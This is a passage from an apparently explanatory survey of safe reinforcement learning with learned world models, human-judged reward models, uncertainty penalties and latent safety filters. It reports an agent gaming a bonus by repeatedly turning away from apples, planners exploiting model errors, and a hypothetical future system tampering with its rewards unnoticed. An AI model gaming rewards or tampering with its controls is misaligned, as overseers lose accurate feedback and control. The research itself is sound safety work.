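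Their annotators agreed on which moments in a video were better, but not on the scale. If one person's curve rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and another's from 0.5 to 0.8, a model trained to reproduce the exact values receives contradictory instructions. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained their model mainly on the order. If the annotator drew frame $q$ at least 0.2 higher than frame $t$ of the same video, the loss is

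$$\max\{0,\; \hat{r}(t) - \hat{r}(q) + 0.1\},$$

which is zero once the model scores $q$ at least 0.1 above $t$. A second term fixes the top of the scale by requiring high predictions for frames that show success and lower ones for the rest. Nothing fixes the bottom in the same way. To use this loss for safety, developers would have to add a similar requirement for unsafe frames, because a video that stays near a cliff edge throughout may contain no better frame to compare with.

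Rahtz and colleagues used curves for the 3D arena but trained the reward model to match their exact values by minimising squared error. The model takes one predicted image at a time and outputs a number between about −1 and 1. One contractor spent eight hours drawing curves on 500 clips that the dynamics model had generated from random actions. The researchers trained a first reward model on these and used it to generate 200 more clips, half optimised for high predicted reward and half for low. Drawing those curves took one contractor another two hours. These totals work out to between half a minute and a minute per curve, although the paper also gives a figure of about 90 seconds.

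Ten hours is little compared with the 160 hours of demonstrations, and even this may have been more than necessary. When Rahtz and colleagues trained reward models on fractions of the data, using more than about 250 curves did not improve the agent. But they measured improvement by the number of apples eaten, which would hardly show that the reward model might still have needed more curves to recognise the edge from unusual angles.

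### Why three-way labels failed in the arena

Rahtz and colleagues also tried the good, unsafe and neutral labels. "Good" meant eating an apple, "unsafe" meant being near the edge or a block, and everything else was neutral. The resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently.

The main reason was that only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few examples of the task. At about a minute per clip, collecting 100 such examples this way would have taken roughly 80 hours. A curve avoids this problem because it rises whenever the agent approaches an apple, whether or not the agent eats it.

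The second round of clips could not easily repair the damage. The optimiser needs a gradient to find clips with high predicted reward, but when a reward model responds only to the instant of eating, small changes in the actions barely change its prediction. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that this made the search harder, but their label-based reward models were too poor to test it. Labels had worked in the racing game, where the car constantly reaches new road.

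### How the instructions define danger

The contractors drew values on a scale from −10 to 10, and the researchers then divided these values by ten. The contractors were to draw 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple and 5 for a close one, rising to 10 when the agent was about to touch it. A second apple did not raise the value.

The contractors had to draw −10 as soon as the agent came too close to a hazard, either the edge or a red block, and never a value between −10 and 0. If the agent was close to both a hazard and an apple, the hazard took priority. The rule is simple to apply, and it creates a safety margin because the low score begins before the fall. But it requires a warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe turns to unsafe almost instantaneously. They suggest recording drops with plastic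 cups, in the hope that the dynamics model will generalise to porcelain.

Hazards take priority only within single frames, while the agent compares whole plans. A plan with five frames at −1 and ten at 0.75 totals 2.5, which is better than the total of 0 for staying on empty floor. The agent could therefore still accept danger in exchange for apples, even though the contractors followed an all-or-nothing rule.

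The contractor also has information that the reward model lacks. A person who has watched the agent turn its back on the cliff knows that the edge is behind it. A reward model that takes a single forward-facing image as input cannot detect the edge, however carefully the contractor draws.

Contractors were told to draw 0 if the video became too blurry or distorted to follow, which is understandable because people can't report a hazard they can't see. But 0 is also the score for safe, empty floor, so the reward model learns to score an unreadable future the same as a safe one. Suppose the video of one plan clearly shows the agent walking to the edge, and the video of another becomes unreadable. The agent will choose the second plan, even though its video may be unreadable because the recordings contain nothing like that situation.

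Scoring unreadable video as unsafe would instead make the agent avoid harmless plans at random, because long predictions in the arena sometimes dissolved for reasons unrelated to danger. Kazantzidis and colleagues let the person skip such clips, which keeps guesses out of the training data but leaves the reward model to extrapolate. It is probably better to skip the clip and penalise uncertain predictions separately, as Pace and colleagues do using disagreement between dynamics models. Rahtz and colleagues did not test any alternative to the neutral score.

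### Balancing rare events

Most frames in a random clip show neither an apple nor a hazard close up, so a reward model that predicted about 0 for everything would have a small average error but be useless. Rahtz and colleagues therefore sorted the frames by the height of the curve and made up each training batch of 40 per cent frames close to an apple, 30 per cent frames close to a hazard and 30 per cent other frames.

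To see the effect, suppose that 2 per cent of the frames show a hazard, 2 per cent a close apple and 96 per cent neither. A random batch of 64 frames contains about one hazard, while a balanced batch contains about 19. Balancing also makes the model more cautious about ambiguous images. Take a blurred view that comes from a hazard in 10 per cent of cases and from empty floor in 90 per cent. Trained on random batches, the model would predict the average, −0.1. In balanced batches, each hazard frame appears 15 times as often as in random ones and each ordinary frame only 0.31 times as often, so the share of hazards among these views rises to

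$$\frac{0.1 \times 15}{0.1 \times 15 + 0.9 \times 0.31} \approx 0.84,$$

and the prediction falls to −0.84. This is a useful bias when a missed hazard costs more than a false alarm. However, balancing adds no new information. The model sees the same few hazards over and over, and it may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

Errors in the curves themselves are easier to find. Rahtz and colleagues trained a small reward model and looked at the curves it fitted worst, many of which had serious mistakes. They corrected these, retrained the model and repeated the process until they found no more problems.

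### The bonus that rewarded turning away

The curves also had a flaw. The score depends on the distance to the nearest apple, and it drops to 0 when the agent eats the apple and makes it vanish, so the best policy would be to walk up to an apple and stand in front of it forever.

Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a programmed bonus. Whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, the agent received an extra 100. This pattern was supposed to mean that the agent had approached an apple and eaten it. But the agent could produce the same pattern by approaching the apple and turning sharply away. It could then look back and turn away again, collecting the bonus each time without eating anything.

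The bonus also failed in the opposite direction. If the reward model predicted 0.65 for an apple right in front of the agent, eating the apple earned nothing extra. People cannot judge distances in a blurry video precisely enough to make a fixed threshold reliable.

As written, the rule would also give the bonus when an apple fades out of the predicted video, when the scene dissolves into a blur, or when the agent steps from an apple into the danger zone, where the prediction falls to −1. Each causes the same drop. The size of the bonus is also a concern, because with the agent's discount factor of 0.99, a plan that spends 50 steps at −1 and then earns the bonus still totals about 21. Rahtz and colleagues report only the trick of turning away, and their agent was seldom unsafe when deployed, but the formula did not rule out the other cases.

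The queries with high predicted reward could not expose this trick, because the optimiser searched for high values of the reward model without the bonus. The search for loopholes has to use the total reward that the agent will later maximise.

Rahtz and colleagues conclude that rewards that measure progress are difficult to use for tasks with several stages, because the score has to drop when one stage ends and the next begins. They also conclude that a reward model that sees single images cannot recognise a change, such as an apple disappearing, so they gave the model for the three-way labels five images at a time.

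### Comparing two clips

People often find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to give either a score. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that comparisons were more consistent than absolute scores, and that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on continuous control tasks. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) says the usual compromise is to show two clips of one to two seconds together.

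The reward model adds up its predictions over each clip and converts the difference into a probability $P$ that the person prefers the first, using the same formula as Sim-OPRL. Let $\mu$ be 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie. Training minimises

$$-\left[\mu \log P + (1-\mu) \log(1-P)\right].$$

Answering the questions takes a moderate amount of time for simple tasks. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), an expert user took between 22 minutes and about an hour to answer all the questions for a task, including time when the policy was training. Users could skip a pair they couldn't judge. Developers can also pretrain the reward model on imperfect demonstrations, which *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* does without any further interaction with the environment.

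A person's choice doesn't show why they made it, which is a drawback for safety. Suppose one car drives fast and briefly touches the grass, while another drives slowly and stays on the road. If the person picks the slow car, the reward model may learn either that touching the grass is bad or that driving fast is bad.

### Adding a reason to the choice

Kazantzidis and colleagues also ask people for their reasons. They introduced the idea in *How to train your agent*, where asking for reasons made an agent safer during learning without requiring more questions. DROPJ applies this idea to clips that a person produces by driving inside the learned model of the racing game. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each supplied 500 pairs of 20-step clips.

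For each pair of clips, the person says whether the first is safe and then whether the second is. If only one is safe, the program counts that one as preferred. If both are unsafe, it records a tie. If both are safe, the person chooses the better one or calls them equal. The label $\mu$ is 1 if the first clip wins because it is the only safe one, and 0.75 if the person chose it over another safe clip. If the second clip wins, the labels are 0 and 0.25 respectively.

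The loss shows what these labels do. It is lowest when $P = \mu$, which means that the total rewards of the two clips differ by

$$R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2) = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For $\mu = 0.75$ this is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. For $\mu = 1$ it has no finite value, so training keeps pushing the two totals apart. A faster clip can therefore gain only a limited advantage over a slower one, while a safe clip's advantage over an unsafe one has no fixed limit. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this priority as a theorem. Their argument shows that answers about safety influence an undecided reward model more strongly than answers about speed do, but it does not limit how often the deployed car will leave the road.

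The treatment of ties is a weakness because a clip with a brief touch of grass and a clip spent entirely on the grass count as equally bad. Comparing them therefore doesn't train the reward model to favour the lesser harm when the agent can't avoid both.

DROPJ differs from ReQueST in who produces the clips and what form the answers take, and it asks all its questions in one batch. Kazantzidis and colleagues built intermediate versions to separate the effects of these changes. In DROS, a person drives but gives three-way labels. In DROP, the person compares clips but cannot declare a tie, while DROPe allows ties. The table shows how much answering time each method needed to produce its best model.

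| Method | Source of the clips | Form of the answer | Seconds per answer | Answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | optimiser | label | 1.7 | 3,675 | 102 |
| DROS | person driving | label | 1.7 | 2,205 | 61 |
| DROP | person driving | comparison | 7.1 | 500 | 59 |
| DROPe | person driving | comparison or tie | 7.4 | 500 | 62 |
| DROPJ | person driving | comparison with reason | 7.9 | 500 | 66 |

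With ReQueST, the person also had to wait for the optimiser, which took more than three minutes per clip, or 242 minutes for the 75 clips used for its best model. In the other methods, the person drove for five minutes in total. The time saving is clear, but the evidence for better driving is weaker. DROS scored higher than ReQueST over ten test episodes each, but the difference could have arisen by chance ($p = 0.06$), and there was no difference in how often the cars drove on the grass.

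Reasons had a clearer effect. The DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than the DROP car ($p = 0.004$) and the DROPe car ($p = 0.02$). It slowed down for bends that the others took too fast, so its score was lower than DROPe's ($p = 0.006$). Comparisons without reasons did not make the car noticeably safer than labels did.

Kazantzidis and colleagues say that all these methods avoid unsafe states during training, while a conventional agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. This does not count the data collection, when they recorded 600 drives in the actual game to train the dynamics model and sometimes left the road on purpose to represent past failures.

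They also tested how mistakes in people's answers affect DROPJ. Randomly changing 60 per cent of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road did little harm. Wrong answers about unsafe clips were much more damaging. The car still worked when up to 10 per cent of those answers were wrong, but failed beyond 15 per cent. A second person who judged the same 600 pairs disagreed with the first on only 2 per cent of the safety questions that both answered, compared with 23 per cent of the others. But both had skipped 172 pairs, many because the video was faulty or ambiguous, so these figures are for the easier cases.

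A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The person now named the most serious problem in each pair, and each type of problem had its own weight. Small changes in the weights had large effects. Lowering the weight for grass from 1 to 0.98 produced a car that hit no other cars and very few potholes but drove on the grass more. This is less surprising given the formula, in which a label of 0.98 limits the difference in reward to about 3.9, while a label of 1 sets no limit. Lowering the weight for collisions made the car hit more potholes too, because collisions pushed it into them.

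The reward model seems to have learned to recognise danger partly by colour. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when they changed both. Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, address this kind of error with reasons such as "avoids collisions". A reason identifies which feature of the clip mattered, and it can apply to many tasks. Their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the comparison methods when conditions changed.

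Developers can also combine formats. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that chooses both the situation to ask about and the form of the question, based on how informative an answer would be, how much effort it would take and how likely the person is to give one. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) trains a safe policy directly from the judgements, without a reward model. In the paper's tests, this did better than methods given the true reward and cost. But without a reward model, a person has no reward predictions to inspect before deployment.

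### When to stop asking

In ReQueST, the person decides when to stop labelling clips. Reddy and colleagues suggest two signs that the reward model is ready. First, the clips with the highest and lowest predicted reward match the person's idea of very good and very bad behaviour. Second, the clips on which the reward models disagree are hard for the person to judge too. If the models still disagree about a car that is plainly on the grass, the person should label more clips.

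Cabi and colleagues usually needed two or three rounds of correction. Their early reward models gave high scores to unwanted behaviour, and annotators corrected this by drawing reward curves for the episodes in which it appeared. But those episodes came from running the policy on the real robot, and safe exploration tries to avoid doing that until the reward model is ready.

Rahtz and colleagues found that the reward model's error on curves it had not seen was a poor guide to how well the agent performed, so it would not make a reliable automatic stopping rule. The test clips did not necessarily show the situations the agent would get into, and the bonus made the agent sensitive to small errors in the predictions. The most informative check was to control the dynamics model from a keyboard and watch the predicted reward change, but this was too slow for comparing many models. They instead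 chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, which they acknowledge would not be possible in the real world. The experiment therefore does not show how a developer without a simulator should choose these settings.

Simple statistics give an idea of how much checking a low risk requires. Suppose a person watches $n$ independent clips of the agent's chosen plans and finds none of them unsafe. If the true share of unsafe clips were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 95 per cent confidence, $p$ is therefore below

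$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 100 clips in a sample are safe, this shows only that fewer than 3 per cent of such clips are unsafe. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 safe clips, or nearly seven hours at eight seconds each. The limit applies only to situations like those in the sample and to behaviour simulated by the dynamics model.

### Whether people can recognise danger

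All these formats assume that a person who sees a dangerous situation will recognise it. Rahtz and colleagues consider this reasonable for the tasks people currently want agents to do. They also relax the requirement slightly, so that a person only has to recognise some wider set of situations that includes all the unsafe ones. For example, a person need not know exactly where a car starts to skid if they can tell that it is going too fast.

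The assumption is weakest for tampering, where an agent interferes with its own rewards or controls. The contractors in the dangerous blocks arena had no trouble because the instructions told them that the red blocks were bad. A future system might tamper in ways that succeed because people do not notice them. The video would then look normal, the person would give it a good score, and the reward model would learn to reward the tampering.

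People may also be unable to tell whether an agent is doing well when its actions have long-term effects, as in Reddy and colleagues' examples of managing a public transport system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments. The clips in the experiments were too short to show such effects. Fifty frames in the 3D arena last less than a second, which is enough to show an agent approaching an edge but not a patient developing a side effect. Longer clips would take more time to judge and would give the dynamics model's errors longer to accumulate.

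Both groups answer that AI systems could help people evaluate. In *recursive reward modelling*, people train assistants on easier tasks, then use them to help judge a harder one. An assistant might summarise a year of simulated train delays, for example, or point out a change in a log file. *Iterated amplification* splits a difficult question into easier parts, has copies of an AI system answer them, and trains the next system on the combined result. In *debate*, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

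For learning from hypothetical behaviour, these remain proposals. Reddy and colleagues used only simulated users, and Rahtz and colleagues' contractors judged the videos without such help. In 2026 Kazantzidis and colleagues still said their method depends on capable users. Assistance also adds a source of error, since a person who relies on an assistant has to know when it is wrong. An assistant that analyses simulated behaviour has only the dynamics model's predictions. If no recording contains a drug's delayed side effect, the effect will probably be missing from the simulated treatment too, so even a careful assistant would be unlikely to find it.

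## Choosing actions with the learned models

An agent with a dynamics model and a reward model can choose actions by comparing predicted futures. In both ReQueST experiments, the agent makes a plan, carries out the first part, and then plans again. This method, called *model-predictive control* (MPC), needs no further training once the two models are ready.

### Planning in the 3D arena

Each round of planning in the 3D arena has five steps.

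1. The encoder condenses all the real images since the start of the episode into a summary of the present situation.
2. A program draws 128 random action sequences of 100 steps. Each starts with between 0 and 100 turns, all to the left or all to the right, and the remaining steps are all forwards.
3. The dynamics model predicts the images that each sequence would produce, and the reward model scores every image.
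4. The program adds up the scores, including the programmed bonus for eating apples. If $\hat{r}_{t+k}$ is the predicted reward $k$ steps ahead, the predicted return is

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1}\, \hat{r}_{t+k}.$$

5. The agent carries out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest return, and a new round begins.

Rahtz and colleagues sampled plans at random because the bonus switches on and off abruptly, which rules out gradient-based search. Even with the predictions running in parallel on 50 machines, a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes. Each episode has 18 rounds, which take about 50 seconds each and together require about 230,000 predicted images. The simulated arena can pause between rounds, but this planning would be too slow for a moving car.

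In about half of the plans, the agent only turns for the first 50 steps, so it can nearly always stay where it is. But in every plan the agent walks in a single straight line, so no plan can take it round a red block to an apple behind it. To reach the apple, the agent has to pick a plan that leads past the block, then turn towards the apple in a later round.

The length of the plans matters too. Suppose a vehicle plans 100 steps ahead, carries out the first 50 before replanning, and needs the distance it covers in 80 steps to stop. If a cliff is 120 steps away, no plan reaches it, so the vehicle drives on. When it replans, the cliff is 70 steps away, too close for it to stop. To be sure of seeing a hazard in time, the vehicle needs a stopping distance no longer than the plan minus the part carried out before replanning, which is 50 steps here.

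Reddy and colleagues used a gradient search, with plans of 500 steps in the navigation task and 50 in the racing game. Their planner scores the *average* predicted state at each step, so a dangerous plan can score well. Suppose a car on a narrow ridge is equally likely to slide off to the left or to the right. The average of the two outcomes is a car in the middle of the ridge, so the planner gives the plan a good score even though the car will fall either way. Sampling several outcomes and averaging their rewards would avoid this error but require more computation.

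Planning lets developers inspect the plans the agent rejected. In one episode, Rahtz and colleagues saw the agent turn away from an apple in plain view. One of the rejected plans went to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it, so the fault lay in the reward model and not in the search.

### How reward constants set the acceptable risk

The risk that the agent will accept follows from the reward constants by a short calculation. Suppose a step brings a benefit worth $G$ with probability $1-p$ and a harm worth $-K$ with probability $p$, while doing nothing is worth 0. The step is worth taking if

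$$(1-p)\,G - pK > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < \frac{G}{G+K}.$$

The agent accepts up to a 1/11 (9.1 per cent) chance of harm with the navigation task's values of 1 and −10. The limit rises to 10/11 (90.9 per cent) with the racing game's values of 10 and −1.

These limits apply to a single step, and risk accumulates over a plan. If each of ten consecutive steps has a 9 per cent chance of harm, each has a positive expected reward under the navigation constants, but the chance of at least one harm is 61 per cent. The benefit also grows if a risky step leads to many good ones. If 100 good steps lie beyond a dangerous passage, $G$ is 100 instead of 1, and the limit under the navigation constants rises to 90.9 per cent, the same as in the racing game.

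Keeping the risk below one in a thousand requires $K = 999\,G$. With a penalty that large, a small error in the reward model can stop the agent from moving. If the model wrongly gives a harmless step a 0.2 per cent chance of being unsafe, a penalty of 999 turns a benefit of 1 into an expected loss of about 1. The constants therefore work as intended only if the predicted probabilities are accurate, and small probabilities are hard to check. Large penalties can also disrupt ordinary trial-and-error learning. Rahtz and colleagues gave their standard agent 1 for each apple and −1 for a fall. When they tried −5 and −10 for a fall, training did not converge.

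In practice, choosing the constants means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and it is not obvious who should decide. The person labelling clips can say which steps are unsafe but never sees the penalty the agent receives for them. The developers understand the formula, but they may profit from a faster agent without being exposed to the danger. The people who work or live near the machine bear the risk, so they have the best claim to set the limit, directly or through a regulator. Few of them could say whether a constant should be −10 or −1,000, but they could say how many collisions a year they would tolerate, and the developers could calculate the constants from that.

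Giving every unsafe outcome the same penalty is also too crude, since it treats a scratched door as being as bad as a broken leg. A large enough benefit outweighs any finite penalty, so a hard limit has to be a separate constraint.

### Why a planner finds the model's errors

A plan can have the highest predicted return because it is good or because the models overestimate its return. Suppose that all 128 plans are equally good, and that the errors in their predicted returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest predicted return would then have an error of about 2.6 on average. With a million plans, it would be about 4.9.

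The effect is stronger when some plans lead to unfamiliar places. Suppose 120 of the plans stay in familiar territory, where prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1, and eight go outside it, where the standard deviation is 5. One of those eight will look best more than nine times out of ten, although they are no better than the rest. Choosing the plan that looks best therefore steers the agent towards the places where its predictions are worst, which may include hazards that careful demonstrators avoided.

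A gradient search can exploit the model's errors more efficiently than random sampling because it changes the actions in the direction that raises the prediction. The arena's search was weaker, with 128 plans of a fixed form, which probably protected the agent from some of these errors. If so, a stronger planner would make the agent more capable when the model is accurate, but also more dangerous when the model is poor.

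### Penalising or ruling out unfamiliar states

Developers can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the dynamics model is uncertain:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \beta\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\beta$ the degree of caution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the general form of the penalty in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Developers usually estimate $u$ from how much the models in an ensemble disagree.

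*MOPO* (2020) proposed this method and proved a guarantee for it. Let $U(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of $u$ when policy $\pi$ runs inside the model. Suppose that the return in the model differs from the real return by at most $\beta U(\pi)$ for every policy. The penalised return, $\tilde{J}(\pi) = J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - \beta U(\pi)$, can then never exceed the real one. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy with the highest penalised return, it follows for any other policy $\pi$ that

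$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \tilde{J}(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \tilde{J}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - 2\beta\, U(\pi).$$

The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the model is accurate. This assumes that $u$ is large wherever the model is wrong, which is false when all the models in an ensemble share an error. The penalty can still be useful in practice, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of it to real robots.

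*MOReL* (2020) treats unfamiliar situations as failures. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the method, a state and action count as unknown if the predictions of the ensemble's members differ by more than a threshold. The dynamics model then sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT:

$$\hat{T}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT}, \\ \text{the predicted next state} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

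The reward in HALT is $-\kappa$, a large negative number, and the agent cannot leave. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 1,000 behind an unfamiliar door. With a penalty of 50 for uncertainty, the agent still goes through. With HALT, the predicted trajectory ends at the door, so its predicted return doesn't include the 1,000. The agent can still use situations missing from the recordings if the models agree about them.

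The reward in HALT has to be low enough to discourage the agent from ending up there. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends predicted trajectories when they enter unreliable regions, but gives them a reward of 0 from then on. That discourages the agent if all other rewards are positive. In the 3D arena, where frames near a hazard score −1, the agent could score better by ending the trajectory than by continuing near a hazard. The contractors' rule of scoring unreadable video as 0 has the same flaw.

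*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that both methods originally assumed a known reward function. An agent that also learns its rewards needs protection against errors in both the dynamics model and the reward model, which Sim-OPRL provides with a separate penalty for each. The ReQueST planners used neither penalty. Reddy and colleagues' planner averaged the reward models' predictions without subtracting anything for disagreement among them.

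### Safety filters inside the learned model

A *safety filter* overrides the planner or policy only when an action would lead to danger. A shield, described earlier, does this with a formal specification. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) showed how to learn a filter for failures that are hard to specify, such as spills. The filter works on the world model's *latent state*, its compressed summary of the robot's sensor data.

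It relies on *reachability analysis*, which finds the states from which failure has become unavoidable. A classifier learns from labelled recordings to give each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative in a failure. The safety value is then

$$V(z_t) = \min\left\{\ell(z_t),\; \max_{a} V(\hat{z}_{t+1})\right\},$$

where $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the predicted state after action $a$. This is the smallest margin on the safest possible path from $z_t$. Suppose the margin is the distance to a cliff edge, and a car 3 metres from the edge needs 4 metres to stop. Its present margin is 3, but its safety value is −1. In principle the value covers dangers at any distance in the future, unlike a plan of fixed length.

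At each step the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold $\delta$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a second learned policy, which always takes the safest action, takes over. The latent state in the paper has 544 numbers, far too many to calculate $V$ exactly, so a network learns to approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Errors in the world model therefore also affect the filter. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which builds a margin for such errors into the planning, notes that most methods of this kind lack formal guarantees.

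In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car that had to avoid two obstacles. The recordings did not show the car entering one of them. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions wrongly learns that driving into the obstacle is harmless.

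They therefore count unfamiliar transitions as failures. An ensemble measures the uncertainty $u$ of each transition, and the new margin is

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

which turns negative if either the classifier detects a failure or $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The measure depends on the starting state and action as well as the result, because a prediction in an unfamiliar situation can look perfectly familiar, like the car in its safe place. The reachability analysis then treats the edge of the familiar region like a cliff, and the fallback policy learns to turn back in time. Seo and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real arm, including in the block-tower game Jenga with a person at the controls. Most of the ways in which the tower can fall were missing from the recordings. They report that the filter detected risks early and reliably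 steered the robot back to safe, familiar behaviour.

Seo and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ using *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from held-back recordings so that, for example, at least 95 per cent of familiar transitions fall below it. This limits false alarms, but it cannot guarantee how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will detect, because the developers have no examples of them.

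Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* how such a filter can fail. They trained a model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low even in the zone, where its predictions were wrong. The earlier filters they tested intervened too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

Their own filter measures the error directly, by comparing the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the next real image. It then considers every state within a radius $q$ of the new prediction and uses the worst value among them:

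$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z).$$

The radius grows after large errors and shrinks after small ones, up to a maximum set from recorded trajectories. In the slippery zone it grew quickly, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal report significantly fewer failures than with earlier filters, both in simulation and on real hardware, with no drop in completed tasks.

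They also prove a limit on how often the real error exceeds the radius. Let $\alpha$ be the target for that share, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ the tolerance used in setting the maximum radius, $\eta$ the speed of adjustment and $T$ the number of steps. With high probability, the share is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \eta}{T\eta}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.05$ and 500 steps, the limit is about 19 per cent. It applies to prediction errors, not crashes, and assumes that the new trajectory resembles those used to set the maximum radius, which could easily be false on a new kind of surface. The method also reacts only after it observes an error. This works on a slippery road, where the car has time to slow down, but may be too late at a cliff, where the first large error may be the fall itself.

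A filter can also miss a danger because the latent state omits it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe and an unsafe state have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. If 100 situations share one latent state and five are unsafe, the filter must either allow those five or block the 95 safe ones too. Developers can reduce the problem by including safety labels in the world model's training or by training a separate encoder on them.

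A robot that detects a danger also needs to choose a better action. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) studies a filter that checks a robot policy's proposed movements, each half a second long. If a proposal is predicted to break a safety rule, the filter checks 15 alternatives from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. When a simulator supplied the predictions, the filter replaced the original proposal in only 3.6 per cent of decisions on one set of tasks and 4.9 per cent on another. If all 16 proposals are unsafe, the robot still carries out the least unsafe one.

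These filters need a classifier that recognises failures. Seo and colleagues trained theirs on recordings with failure labels, as did Cao and Bansal. ReQueST's method of asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour could supply those labels without anyone causing the failures, if the world model can show failures convincingly.

### Planning compared with imitation and offline learning

Developers who have recordings could also train an agent to imitate them or use offline reinforcement learning. The table compares these options with planning.

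| | Imitation | Offline reinforcement learning | Planning with learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings needed | good demonstrations of the task | varied behaviour with rewards | varied behaviour; no rewards or task demonstrations |
| Performance ceiling | about the level of the demonstrators | can exceed them by combining parts of recordings | can exceed them, as far as the models are accurate |
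| States outside the recordings | no guidance | people can judge only recorded states | people can judge predicted states |

Reddy and colleagues initialised the reward model with a few mediocre labelled demonstrations, but the agent still outperformed the demonstrator. In the navigation task, it went straight to the goal, although the demonstrator had taken a winding path. In the racing game, it drove faster than the cautious demonstrator and covered more new road.

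Imitation also has trouble recovering from mistakes. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of steps and never returns once it has left the states that the demonstrators visited. It would spend about 307 steps of a 900-step episode off course on average. A planner starts each round from the agent's actual state, so it can correct a mistake if the dynamics model covers that state. However, an imitator does not search for high predictions, so it does not tend to seek out a model's errors. If the demonstrators were careful and the task is routine, imitation may well be safer.

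Offline reinforcement learning can use the same human judgements as ReQueST, but only on recorded behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues expect it to need more judgements for the same result. They add that, without a simulator, developers can estimate the safety of an offline agent only by running it in the real world. A dynamics model could in principle provide this estimate instead, but theirs was not accurate enough over whole episodes. The two approaches overlap, since MOPO and MOReL are offline methods that learn a dynamics model.

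The case for planning is based mostly on argument rather than experiment. Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with a standard agent, a random agent and variants of ReQueST, but not with an imitation agent or an offline learner trained on the same 160 hours of demonstrations. The closest evidence comes from Dreamer 4, which did better than an agent that imitated the recorded players.

### Continuing to learn after release

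An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will never find out which unfamiliar places are safe. To improve after release, it has to try new actions in the real world, which brings back the safe exploration problem.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) uses a world model to make this learning safer. One policy sets nearby subgoals, and a second learns to reach them along trajectories that the model predicts to be safe. To limit the effect of accumulating errors, training checks one randomly chosen step of each predicted trajectory rather than every step. The agent stayed within its safety budget on long navigation and manipulation tasks where earlier methods failed. But the world model and the safety classifier first learn from 30,000 random steps in the environment, which could be unacceptable for a physical robot.

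*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a *policy prior*, a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly. Developers can train it in an imperfect simulator or on recordings. The paper's method, SOOPER, lets the agent experiment as long as the policy prior could still take over and keep the total cost within a budget $d$.

For each proposed action, SOOPER estimates the future cost if the agent takes that action and the cautious policy does everything afterwards:

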